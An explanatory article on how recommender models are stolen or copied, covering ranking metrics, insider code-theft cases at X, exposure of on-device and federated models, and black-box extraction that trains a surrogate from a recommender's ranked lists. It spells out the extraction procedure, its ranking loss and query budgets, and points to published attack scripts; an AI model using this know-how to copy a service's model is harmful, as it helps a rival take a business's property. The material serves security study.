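# Theft and extraction of recommender models, and the difficulty of proving ownership

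## What does a recommender model do, and what counts as stealing one?

A recommender model is a trained model that scores the items in a catalogue for a particular user and returns the best-scoring ones. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films, and social networks use them to fill the feed. Owners worry about theft because the models are valuable. Some services build their own and want to keep a lead over competitors (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2024, *Watermarking Recommender Systems*). Others commission a model from an outside developer on terms that typically forbid passing it on. Either kind of owner may notice that a rival service's recommendations closely resemble their own. What counts as copying the model, and how the owner could prove it, depends on which part of the recommender the rival took.

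### From a viewing history to a ranked list

A film service has five films that Ana, an invented user, has not seen. The service keeps an interaction history, which records which users watched what, and in what order. Training turns that history into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each item or user in the model. Items that play a similar part in people's histories tend to end up with similar numbers. Real embeddings are long and their numbers have no labels, but this example uses only two numbers, one roughly for suspense and the other for humour.

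Ana has mostly watched thrillers, so the model represents her as (0.9, 0.2). To score a film, it multiplies her first number by the film's first number, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the results.

| Film | Embedding | Score for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Spy thriller | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.83 |
| Heist film | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.82 |
| Courtroom drama | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.54 |
| Romantic comedy | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.27 |
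| Nature documentary | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.13 |

The service then shows the top-k list, the k highest-ranked items. With k = 3, Ana gets the spy thriller, the heist film and the courtroom drama, in that order. She does not see the scores, so she cannot know that the first two nearly tied and the courtroom drama scored much lower. An outsider studying the service usually cannot see the scores either. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who sees ranked lists of up to 100 items but no scores.

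### The models and datasets in most experiments

Early recommenders ignored the order in which people watched things. A sequential recommender predicts the next item from the ordered list of items a user has interacted with. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) divides such a model into three parts. An embedding layer looks up the numbers for each past item, a sequence encoder condenses them into one representation (Ana's pair of numbers, 0.9 and 0.2), and an output layer converts that representation into a score for every item in the catalogue.

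Three architectures appear in most of the copying experiments, and they differ mainly in the encoder. NARM processes the history one item at a time with a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each step, and adds an attention mechanism that gives some steps more weight than others. SASRec replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the design behind current language models, and lets each position use information directly from the positions before it. BERT4Rec also uses a transformer, but each position can use information from both earlier and later positions, and the model learns by predicting items masked out of the history.

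The datasets are public. MovieLens-1M holds film ratings from a non-commercial recommendation site, Steam holds reviews of video games, and Amazon Beauty holds reviews of beauty products. Yue and colleagues used them in these sizes:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Average history | User–item pairs with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,416 | 166 items | 4.84% |
| Steam | 334,542 | 13,046 | 13 items | 0.10% |
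| Amazon Beauty | 40,226 | 54,542 | 9 items | 0.02% |

Beauty has more products than users, and a model has only nine or so purchases per person to learn from. (Strictly, nine reviews: researchers count each review or rating as an interaction, so "what Ana watches next" really means "what she reviews next". A commercial service would have clicks, skips and viewing times as well.)

### Scoring a list and comparing two lists

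To test a sequential recommender, researchers hold back the last item of each user's history and check where the model ranks it. Recall@k is the share of users for whom the held-back item appears in the top-k list. NDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on the position. When there is one right item and it stands at rank r within the top k, its value is

1 / log₂(r + 1),

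which comes to 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Outside the top k it is zero. Suppose Ana goes on to watch the heist film. The model had it second, so for her Recall@3 is 1, Recall@1 is 0 and NDCG@3 is 0.63.

Both metrics compare a model with what users did. To compare two models, Yue and colleagues define Agreement@k as the number of items that the models' top-k lists share for the same input, divided by k. The original is called the target model, and an imitation of it is called the surrogate model. The target's list for Ana was spy thriller, heist film, courtroom drama. If the surrogate's list is heist film, spy thriller, romantic comedy, the lists share two of three items, so Agreement@3 is 2/3, or about 0.67. Agreement@1 is 0 because the lists start with different films. Order within the top k doesn't affect Agreement@k, so a surrogate list with the target's three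 films in reverse would give an Agreement@3 of 1.

### Why the same model can score 19% or 80%

Ranking a whole catalogue for every test user is slow, so many papers instead rank the right item against 100 others drawn at random and compute Recall@10 on those 101 candidates. Yue and colleagues do this, following the SASRec paper. The resulting figures are high, and anyone who reads the literature on model copying without knowing how they were computed will badly overestimate how well these models predict.

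If the model ranks the right item at position r in a catalogue of n items, a randomly drawn wrong item ranks above it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* gives the example of an item at position 100 out of 10,000. Its exact Recall@10 is 0. But if 99 wrong items are drawn at random, on average only about one of them outranks it, so the item lands near second place and its sampled Recall@10 is 1. With 100 random competitors, being in the top ten roughly means being in the best tenth of the catalogue. For Beauty, that is anywhere in the first 5,400 or so products.

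Dallmann and colleagues scored the same trained models both ways. SASRec on MovieLens-1M had a Recall@10 of 0.185 over the whole catalogue and 0.798 against 100 random items. For BERT4Rec a similar gap appears between two papers that trained the model separately on the same datasets:

| Recall@10, BERT4Rec | Whole catalogue (Zhang and colleagues) | Against 100 random items (Yue and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
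| MovieLens-1M | 20.2% | 80.6% |
| Steam | 19.9% | 84.6% |
| Amazon Beauty | 3.0% | 51.5% |

Sampling inflates scores and can also change which model scores best. On MovieLens-1M, Dallmann and colleagues found that BERT4Rec was the worst of four models when ranking the whole catalogue, but the best when they drew the 100 competing items according to popularity. Repeating the draw does not help, because the error is bias rather than noise. Krichene and Rendle offer a correction that scales the sampled rank back up to catalogue size, but their main advice is to avoid sampling. Researchers still use sampled metrics to compare their results with earlier work. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) used them only to check its results against the original paper's, and ranked every item elsewhere.

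Agreement also depends on the pool of candidates. Two lists of ten picked at random from the same 101 items share about one item, an Agreement@10 of 0.1, whereas two random lists from the whole Beauty catalogue would share almost none. Yue and colleagues most likely measured agreement on lists from the full catalogue, although they describe their 101-item procedure just before they introduce both kinds of measure. One of their surrogates on Beauty predicts users' choices far better than chance, yet its Agreement@10 is 0.043, below what random picking from 101 items would give. If they did use the full catalogue, high agreement is much harder to reach than high recall in their results.

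### Code, parameters, data and behaviour

Stealing "the algorithm" can mean taking a recommender's source code, trained parameters or interaction data, or copying its behaviour. A thief who has one of these does not necessarily have the others.

Source code is the program that trains the model and assembles the lists. Twitter published much of its own in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the release included the feed-ranking code but no data, and that key parameters, feature sets and model weights were missing or abstracted. The release did disclose some of the service's rules. According to an accompanying file, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. A former Twitter executive therefore went rather far in telling Fortune (2023) that releasing the code without the training set was "completely dishonest". In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released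 the code of a new system, which uses a transformer in place of hand-written rules, PPC Land (2026) reported. Wiedemann observes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that preferences once written in the source code are now inside the trained model. An outsider with only that code would therefore lack them. In May X (2026) added pre-trained model files and a script that uses them to run the retrieval and ranking steps.

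Such files hold the parameters, the numbers that training produces, such as the embeddings in Ana's table. Security researchers usually use "model" to mean the architecture and the parameters together. A rival who obtains both can run the recommender without repeating the training.

A recommender's parameters are learned from interaction data, so a competitor with that data can train a new model using its own code. Someone who keeps the code but changes the data gets a different recommender, and the sale of TikTok's American business has turned this into a practical dispute. In January 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, moved the business into a joint venture with mostly American owners. In a letter to the venture, Senator Markey (2026) wrote that ByteDance had licensed its algorithm to it, which he regards as a continuing tie, and he asked separately about the source code, the models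 due for retraining and the user data. The Justice Department, however, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that it would be inaccurate to attribute the current codebase to ByteDance, because the venture is retraining and updating the algorithm on American users' data.

The opinion interprets a statute about government phones, relies on a letter from the venture itself, and does not decide who owns the algorithm. It also conflates parameters with code, though retraining replaces the parameters and can leave the code unchanged.

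The remaining target is the model's behaviour, meaning which list it recommends for a given user history. A rival can copy this without access to the model's files by querying the model and training a surrogate on its answers. This is called model extraction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts approximating a model's behaviour as model stealing, alongside obtaining its architecture, training settings or weights. In this literature, "stealing" is a security term and does not imply that anyone has broken a law.

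### Accurate copies and faithful copies

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of how good a copy of a model's behaviour is. Accuracy is how well the copy performs the task, which for a recommender means predicting what users choose. Fidelity is how closely the copy's outputs match the target's, including its mistakes. The two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to repeat mistakes that an accurate one should avoid.

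Ana's case shows that accuracy can conflict with matching the target. The target ranked the spy thriller first, but she watched the heist film. The surrogate was more accurate for her because it departed from the target and ranked the heist film first.

In real experiments too, the copy whose recall is closer to the target's can be the less faithful imitation. Yue and colleagues used different sets of queries to make two copies of a BERT4Rec model trained on Steam. The target's Recall@10 was 0.846. One copy scored 0.838 but had the same top item as the target only 19.9% of the time. The other scored 0.793 and had the same top item 70.8% of the time. Recall here was measured against 100 random items, a lenient test on which rather different models can look alike.

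The strictest form of fidelity is what Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input. Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different parameters. Doubling every number in the film embeddings and halving those in Ana's leaves each score in her table unchanged, though it changes every stored number except the courtroom drama's zero. Neural networks allow many such changes that leave the output the same, so queries alone can never establish which version the target's owner has stored.

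Accuracy is enough for a rival who only wants to offer good recommendations, but fidelity is more useful to an owner trying to recognise a copy. Shared mistakes are especially useful, because any competent model will get many of the easy predictions right.

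## How can a recommender be taken without querying it?

The most direct way to copy a recommender is to obtain its files. Engineers and outside developers routinely handle these files, as do users' phones in some designs. The files go out of date, though, because a recommender has to rank the current catalogue for current users. Whoever takes them still needs recent interaction data, an item table (the embeddings of everything in the catalogue) that covers current items, and a serving system that can assemble a list while the page loads.

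There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone stealing a trained recommender. The best-known incidents involve source code at one company, Twitter (now X).

### Staff, contractors and leaked code

In December 2025 X sued Yao Yue, its former head of infrastructure optimisation and performance, and her new company, IOP Systems. Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) that X accuses her of downloading 6 million lines of source code to USB drives. Meeker (2025) points out in *X Sues Over Open Source "Exfiltration"* that these are only X's allegations.

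X says the code keeps the platform running on as little computing power as possible, so it is infrastructure rather than a recommender. However, a rival who had taken a recommender would need something like it to serve recommendations quickly.

X says it discovered the alleged theft almost two years late. Expert Institute's *X Corp Accuses Former Engineer of Massive Code Theft* reports that a former supervisor told the company in October 2024 that Yue had talked openly about taking code. X then reviewed her account activity and found a large download. It could therefore base its accusation on a witness and access records, without having to notice a resemblance between two products.

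An engineer or contractor who took a recommender's code and trained parameters could run it at once, but would lose access to the new interactions that keep it current. In November 2026 a Hawaii software company accused its chief technology officer of working with independent contractors to take an AI tool, according to Law360's *Software Co. Sues CTO Over Alleged AI Trade Secret Use*. Such suits are becoming common. Lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and to how little other legal protection AI technology has.

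After a leak, the owner may not know who has the code. In March 2023 Twitter discovered parts of its source code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. A user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast had posted them, according to D'Innocenzio (2023), in *Elon Musk thinks he's getting targeted by a hacker called 'FreeSpeechEnthusiast'*. In its takedown notice, Twitter described the material only as "proprietary source code for Twitter's platform and internal tools". The repository had been removed, so TorrentFreak could not establish what it had contained (*Twitter Hunts Down Github User Who Leaked Company's Source Code*), and it is unclear whether the leak included the recommender.

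Accounts also differ on how long the code was public. TorrentFreak says it was posted and removed on the same day, while Fortune (2023) mentions reports that it may have been online for months. Twitter also wanted information about forks, the copies that other GitHub users make of a repository. A federal court ordered GitHub to reveal the leaker's identity, and in the same week Twitter itself published much of its recommendation code, as DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up* recounts. Anyone later found with Twitter's recommendation code could have gotten it from the leak or from Twitter's own release.

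### Suppliers with more than one client

A developer who builds a recommender for one client already has the code and may well have the trained parameters. The developer can reuse them for a second client without breaking into any system, and sometimes without even breaching a contract.

The supplier can reuse item embeddings only where the two clients' catalogues overlap, because each embedding represents a particular item. Two film services that license many of the same titles could share much of an item table, but a bookshop would have to train its own. Even a shared table would reflect the tastes of the first client's users rather than the second's.

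There seems to be no documented public case of a supplier doing this with a recommender. The nearest evidence is *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of machine-learning models inside phone apps. It extracted protected models from 18 apps and found that 347 apps used the same models with the same protection. App developers had bought half of the extracted models from commercial suppliers such as SenseTime. Much of the repetition was presumably ordinary licensing. An owner who finds a match for its recommender at another company should therefore first ask whether the two share a supplier, and what the contract allowed.

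Under an ordinary development contract, the supplier sees all of the buyer's data and models, but some researchers have designed systems for buyers and suppliers who do not trust each other. *Hiding Your Awful Online Choices Made More Efficient and Secure* (2024) assumes that a data owner wants to hide its dataset and models from the cloud company that computes the recommendations, and that the cloud company wants to hide its algorithm from the data owner. The data owner hands over its models only as secret shares, which are fragments that reveal nothing on their own. If it generates the models carefully, even several clients who collude with the cloud company cannot recover the full dataset.

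### Models on phones and in federated training

Some apps run their models on the user's phone, so anyone who installs the app has a copy of the model. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes watermarks for such models, cites earlier work finding that most on-device models have no protection.

Encryption gives limited protection because the phone has to decrypt a model before running it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* analysed 82 apps and found that decrypted models could remain in memory for long periods. More than 81% of the apps in the study contained models that a thief could use directly. A model still needs code to prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs, but *THEMIS* describes an existing tool that copies that code out of the app as well.

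None of these figures is specific to recommenders, and recommenders may be less exposed than most models because of their size. X's documentation for a small public version of *Phoenix*, the transformer model that selects and ranks its posts, lists about 3 MB of network weights and 1.4 GB of embedding tables for each of its two stages. The tables make up over 99% of the total, and few apps could include them. A recommender on a phone is more likely to hold part of the item table and rank candidates that a server has already picked. Someone who extracted it would get the scoring network but not most of the catalogue.

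Federated training exposes more. To protect privacy, each participant trains on its own data and sends only updates to a central server, which combines them into one model. In *FedeRank* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2020), for instance, each user's device trains a personal model so that the server never collects the user's data. But participants must have the model to train it. According to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025), user embeddings usually stay on the device, while the server and the participants share the item embeddings and the function that computes scores.

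If Ana's film service worked like this, her phone would keep her own pair of numbers, (0.9, 0.2), and receive the whole film table. She could then work out the service's list for any imagined user without sending the service a query. For a comedy lover at (0.2, 0.9), the romantic comedy scores 0.83, the heist film 0.61 and the spy thriller 0.27.

She would still lack other people's histories and embeddings, and her table would stop improving once she left the training. Those are serious gaps for an individual, but according to the survey, participants can also be companies, which have their own users and interaction data. A company that leaves with the shared model lacks very little beyond future updates. It also received the model legitimately, so the owner has no intrusion to discover. No public incident of this kind appears to be on record, but the risk follows from how the training works.

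### What X's published code gives a rival

X has published more of its recommender with each release. The January 2026 version showed that a reply counts in a post's favour and a block counts against it, but not by how much, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that on 13 August the company added those numbers, its filters, its spam scoring and the code that trains and serves Phoenix. The public codebase became 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch account in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

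| Part of the recommender | Published by X | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, ranking, filtering and serving code | Some switches and supporting systems |
| Ranking weights | Values at the time of each release | Changes made since |
| Trained parameters | A small model, frozen in May 2026 | The larger production model, which X trains continuously |
| Data | Synthetic data and about 537,000 sports posts | Users' interaction histories |

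The weights are the part that attracted most attention. Phoenix predicts the probability of each reaction a viewer might have to a post, and the ranking code combines them:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is its weight. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, sharing by copied link 20 and a report −234. Take a post for which Phoenix predicts a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.01% of a report (invented figures). Its score is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.127. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, the code multiplies that by 0.75.

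The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of likes and reports, not their counts. X added a note explaining this the next day, after some early readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score noticeably. A rival can easily copy the −234 weight, but X chose it to suit its own users' habits and Phoenix's predictions. On a service where people report posts more readily, the same weight would push far more posts down the ranking.

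The weights also keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reader's account by Mick of the early December 2026 release, lists five successive weights for "not interested" since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. The penalty still fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months. Someone still running the August values would have a feed with a noticeably different balance.

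The trained parameters are harder to use elsewhere. Outsiders can run the small model that X released in May, but the posts supplied with it come from a single six-hour window, and X's current filters discard anything older than 48 hours. The embedding tables would not help a rival recommend its own posts either. Phoenix converts a post's ID into row numbers to look up its embedding, and a rival's IDs would lead to rows that X had trained on unrelated posts. The rival would have to train new tables on its own users' reactions, which is most of the work.

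*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the advertising auction, the store of who follows whom and the code that builds each user's action history as supporting systems that were left out. Even complete code would not reveal all of a recommender's effects. In 2023 the published ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Only Twitter could have measured the resulting change in reach, which the Knight First Amendment Institute explained could have been smaller or larger than the multiplier because it depends on how users respond and how the algorithm then responds to them.

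So a rival gets a good engineering head start, especially now that the training and serving code is public. But it still lacks X's users, and a social network's recommender is worth little without them.

### Why publication complicates a later claim

X released the August code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep certain notices. Before that, a competitor with X's exact ranking weights would have had to explain how it got them, but now it can say they came from GitHub. To show illicit copying, X would need a match with something it never published, or evidence that the competitor had the material before the release date. The changing weights might occasionally help, since a value that X used only between two releases would be hard to explain innocently.

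Two recommenders may also have similar code because both were built from the same earlier code. X adapted the transformer in Phoenix from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had already released openly. A rival who started from Grok-1 could arrive at a similar design without opening X's repository. X has also said it will consider code that outsiders submit, and if it accepts any, some of the published code will not be X's own work.

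The small trained model also complicates behavioural evidence. X trained it on the same engagement data as the production system, so the two probably share some tendencies and mistakes. A company that openly built on the public model could reproduce those mistakes, and an owner would be wrong to treat them as signs of theft. X's documentation includes no figure for how closely the two models' rankings agree, so it is hard to judge how common such mistakes would be.

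The owner may also dispute having authorised the release. Meeker describes a pattern in which employees push their company to publish software, or publish it themselves without permission, and then leave to build a competing product on it. A 2020 lawsuit made that accusation over NGINX, a web server program, and was dismissed. X's complaint against Yue similarly alleges that after her dismissal she pressed a former colleague to get the release of certain data logs approved. Meeker thinks a dispute over authorisation is less likely in that case because the company had an approval process. Firms without one can end up arguing over whether they ever had exclusive rights to the code.

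Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published, a doubt several Slashdot readers raised in August. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* found no sign that the 2023 code was inauthentic, but did not confirm that it was authentic. If X accused a rival of copying its live system, the public repository would not be enough evidence, and X would have to produce the live system's records from the relevant date. X may also change again how much of its code is public. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised to open the whole codebase, though Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

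## How can a rival copy a recommender from its recommendations alone?

A rival without any of a recommender's files can still send it viewing histories, save the lists it returns, and train a new model to produce the same lists. In 2021, Yue and colleagues showed that this works on sequential recommenders even when the rival has no real user data. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) call that study the first to expose recommenders to extraction with made-up data. Later methods build on the 2021 study. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep its way of inventing histories and add to its training objective in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*.

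Researchers had already extracted image and text classifiers, but recommenders looked harder to copy. Someone copying an image classifier can send it photographs from anywhere, but a viewing history is a list of one service's item IDs, so a rival can't use histories from another service. Some image attacks also improve their queries by changing pixels slightly, which doesn't work with item IDs because they are discrete.

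### What the rival needs to know

The rival in the 2021 experiments can submit a history and receive the target's 100 highest-ranked items, but it has no access to the target's parameters, no training data and no figures on which items are popular. In the main experiments it also knows the target's architecture, such as SASRec. In a separate set of experiments, it does not know the architecture.

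The method also requires a list of the items in the catalogue, because it starts each history from a random item and later uses random items for comparison. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption. It is mild for a shop, because a shop has to show people what it sells.

A bigger assumption is that the target will answer any history the rival invents. Yue and colleagues trained the targets themselves, on MovieLens-1M, Steam and Amazon Beauty, and could query them freely. A live service might not allow that. Lists of 100 items are also generous. When Zhao and colleagues used their own method to copy a NARM model trained on Beauty, the copies improved as the lists grew from 10 items to 200.

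### Histories made from the target's own lists

The simplest way to invent a user's history is to pick items at random. The result might be a war documentary followed by a cartoon and then a slasher film, which hardly anyone would watch in that order. Yue and colleagues use random histories as a baseline.

Their own method builds each history from the target's recommendations. The rival starts with one random item, submits it as a complete history and saves the 100 recommendations it gets back. It picks one of those at random, adds it to the history and submits the longer history. It repeats this until the history has 200 items for MovieLens-1M, or 50 for Steam and Beauty.

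On Ana's film service, the rival might start with the heist film and pick the courtroom drama from the list that comes back. It would then ask what to recommend to someone who has watched those two films in that order. Repeating this creates an imaginary viewer whose tastes come from the target's predictions.

This works because the target's lists contain plausible next choices, and a chain of them looks somewhat like a real history. Language models produce text similarly, by repeatedly adding a likely next word. Yue and colleagues expect such queries to be hard to detect because they resemble ordinary browsing, but they did not test this.

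Picking items at random from the list lets the same starting item lead to different histories. If the rival always took the first item on the list, the starting item would determine the entire history, and MovieLens-1M's 3,416 films could produce at most 3,416 different histories, fewer than the 5,000 in the main experiments. Favouring items near the top of the list worked about as well as giving all 100 the same chance.

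In *Sim4Rec*, however, Wang, Su and colleagues found that these histories lean heavily towards popular items and repeat themselves, sometimes containing little more than a single item. Zhao and colleagues tracked the lists from a NARM model trained on Beauty and found that after 50 rounds, almost every product had already appeared on an earlier list. The rival therefore keeps asking about the same small part of the catalogue and learns little about the rest.

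Random histories cover the catalogue evenly but have no sensible order. Zhao and colleagues measured how far random and self-generated histories were from the real data. Their averages imply that the random histories were closer in how often each item appears, and the self-generated ones in which items follow each other.

### Training the surrogate on ranked lists

The rival now has a large set of histories, along with the list the target recommended at each stage of each history. A 200-item history gives 199 training examples, because the method treats the first two items, the first three, and so on up to the full history as separate examples. The rival trains a new model on these examples until its rankings resemble the target's. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

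Distillation normally uses the original model's probabilities. Here the rival has only an order, so Yue and colleagues wrote a loss for ranked lists. (A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.) Take one history and the target's top k items for it. Let s₁ to sₖ be the surrogate's scores for those items, in the target's order, and let n₁ to nₖ be its scores for k items drawn at random from the catalogue, known as negatives. The loss is

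1/(k − 1) × Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/k × Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂).

The first sum trains the copy to reproduce the order of the list. For each of the k − 1 pairs of neighbouring items, it adds a penalty unless the higher-ranked item outscores the next by at least the margin λ₁. The second sum trains the copy to pick the items that belong on the list. For each of the k items, it adds a penalty unless the item outscores its own negative by at least λ₂.

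The target recommended Ana a spy thriller, a heist film and a courtroom drama, in that order. Suppose a half-trained surrogate scores them 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, which reverses the first two, and gives three random films from a larger catalogue 0.5, 1.8 and 0.2. The margins are 0.5 and 1.0, the values Yue and colleagues used for the Steam dataset.

| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Heist film against spy thriller | 2.4 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
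| Courtroom drama against heist film | 1.0 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| First negative against spy thriller | 0.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Second negative against heist film | 1.8 − 2.4 + 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third negative against courtroom drama | 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The order part is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, the negatives part is (0 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.20, and the loss is 0.65. To reduce the loss, training raises the scores of the spy thriller and the courtroom drama and lowers those of the second and third negatives. It pushes the heist film's score down because the film should rank below the spy thriller, and up because it should be further above its negative. The downward push is stronger (1/2 against 1/3), so the score drops a little.

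The second negative, at 1.8, outscores the courtroom drama, at 1.0, but the loss doesn't penalize this error because it compares that negative only with the heist film. Such missed errors should matter less with many histories and many random draws.

A more lasting limitation is that the lists don't show how close the target's scores were. The target scored Ana's three films 0.83, 0.82 and 0.54, but the loss requires the same margin between each film and the next. On a full list of 100 items, a margin of 0.5 at every step would put the first score at least 49.5 above the last. A surrogate is unlikely to achieve that for every history and will probably get many near-ties wrong. Some of those near-ties will fall around tenth place, where a small error changes which items make the top ten.

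A rival could use published code instead of programming any of this. In *RecSys Extraction Attack*, Yue, He and colleagues provide one script that trains a target and another that makes the copy, using any of the three architectures.

### How close the copies came

In the main experiments each surrogate had the same architecture as its target, and the rival used 5,000 invented histories. These are averages over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, calculated from the results that Yue and colleagues report for each model:

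| Dataset | Target's Recall@10 | Copy's Recall@10, random histories | Copy's Recall@10, self-generated | Agreement@10, random histories | Agreement@10, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.536 | 0.667 |
| Steam | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.563 | 0.697 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.509 | 0.429 | 0.446 | 0.256 | 0.358 |
| All three | 0.724 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.452 | 0.574 |

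On average, the copies kept about 94.5% of the target's Recall@10, with almost no difference between self-generated and random histories. But Agreement@10 was higher with self-generated histories, at 0.574 compared with 0.452 for random ones. The copy's first choice matched the target's 48% of the time with self-generated histories and 32% with random ones.

Nonsense histories still produce copies with good recall. Yue and colleagues point out that the lists are the target's real output, and that they reflect the last item in the history. A surrogate trained on them learns what the target recommends after each film, which is a large part of predicting what people watch next. It learns less about how the target combines a whole history, so its lists differ more from the target's.

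An agreement of 0.574 means that fewer than six of the ten items match. That is somewhat below the Agreement@10 of 0.60 to 0.81 that Zhao and colleagues achieved by training copies on a limited number of the target's actual training histories. No copy trained this way is likely to agree perfectly with the target, because training involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted the same image classifier using the same labelled data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and the resulting models agreed on about 93.4% of test images.

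Self-generated histories do better on average, but their advantage is not secure. Zhao and colleagues reran the 2021 method with 5,000 histories and again found that self-generated histories gave higher agreement on Steam for all three architectures. On Beauty, random histories did better for all three. With BERT4Rec on Beauty, random histories gave an Agreement@10 of 0.701, and self-generated ones 0.244. In the 2021 results, random histories gave only 0.043 for the same model and dataset. No single result from either study deserves much weight, because these two results differ by a factor of 16 in what is nominally the same experiment.

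### What a budget of 5,000 means

Yue and colleagues count each complete history as one unit of the rival's query budget. This makes sense as a count of fake users, but it greatly understates the number of lists. The target returns a list every time the history grows by an item, so 5,000 histories of 200 items can require

5,000 × 200 = 1,000,000 lists.

The target had about the same amount of data to learn from. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) contains 1 million ratings from 6,000 users, so the rival needs roughly one list for every rating and nearly as many fake users as the service has real ones. Each list gives the rival more information than each rating gave the service, because a list puts 100 films in order. Collecting the lists at one per second would take about twelve days.

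For Steam and Beauty, the histories stop at 50 items, so copying a model takes at most 250,000 lists. Zhao and colleagues count 4.2 million interactions in Steam and about 354,000 in Beauty. Copying a Steam model therefore takes far fewer lists than there were interactions, while for Beauty the two numbers are of the same order of magnitude.

A rival using random histories could in principle avoid most of these requests by asking for a list only after each history is complete. It would then have only 5,000 lists, and its copy would probably be much worse. A rival using self-generated histories can't do this, because it must see each list before choosing the next item.

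Fewer histories can still work on dense data. Yue and colleagues found that agreement rose quickly before levelling off as they added histories. When Wang and colleagues reran the method with 1,000 histories, a NARM copy on MovieLens-1M reached an Agreement@10 of 0.689, compared with 0.747 in the original study with 5,000. But a SASRec copy on Beauty reached 0.125, compared with 0.357 in the original study.

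### Why sparse data makes copying harder

A fixed budget covers a small catalogue much more thoroughly than a large one. If the million entries in the MovieLens histories were spread evenly over the films, each film would appear about 290 times. Each Steam game would appear 19 times, and each Beauty product fewer than five. Since self-generated histories favour popular items, many Beauty products would not appear at all.

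Yue and colleagues tested the effect of sparse data by removing users and items with fewer than k interactions from the Beauty dataset. They trained new target models on the remaining data and copied each with 5,000 self-generated histories. Average Agreement@10 over the three architectures was 0.59 for k = 5, 0.67 for k = 6, and 0.73 for both k = 7 and k = 8, compared with 0.36 on the ordinary version of Beauty.

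Researchers who removed rare products from a dataset concluded that denser data makes a model easier to copy. But removing rare products also shrinks the catalogue, so the rival's histories cover more of it and the surrogate has fewer wrong items to pick. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters to an owner, because either way a service with a few thousand popular items is easier to copy than one with a huge catalogue that people barely use.

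### Copying without knowing the architecture

Yue and colleagues also used each of the three architectures to copy the other two. NARM was the best surrogate, with an average Agreement@10 of 0.597 over all targets and datasets, followed by SASRec at 0.548 and BERT4Rec at 0.471.

Those averages include the cases where target and surrogate match. Without those cases, NARM copies of the two transformer models scored about 0.58, slightly better than the roughly 0.55 the transformers scored when each was copied with its own architecture. So a rival who knew nothing about the target's design could have chosen NARM, the only one of the three that isn't a transformer, without getting a worse copy on average.

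Later experiments are less encouraging for a rival that doesn't know the target's architecture. Zhao and colleagues, using their own method, got the best results when the copy and the target had the same architecture, and argue that owners should keep their architectures secret. When Wang and colleagues reran the 2021 method with 1,000 histories, SASRec copies of a SASRec model on Steam had an Agreement@10 of 0.502, but NARM copies of the same model had only 0.187. The smaller number of histories may explain part of this gap, because a copy with a different architecture presumably needs more examples. The NARM copy still kept 91% of the target's Recall@10.

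### When a useful copy looks little like the original

The clearest example in the 2021 results is BERT4Rec on Beauty. The target's Recall@10 was 0.515 and the copy's was 0.454, or 88% as high. But the two models' top-ten lists shared only about three products (an Agreement@10 of 0.29), and their first products matched less than a fifth of the time.

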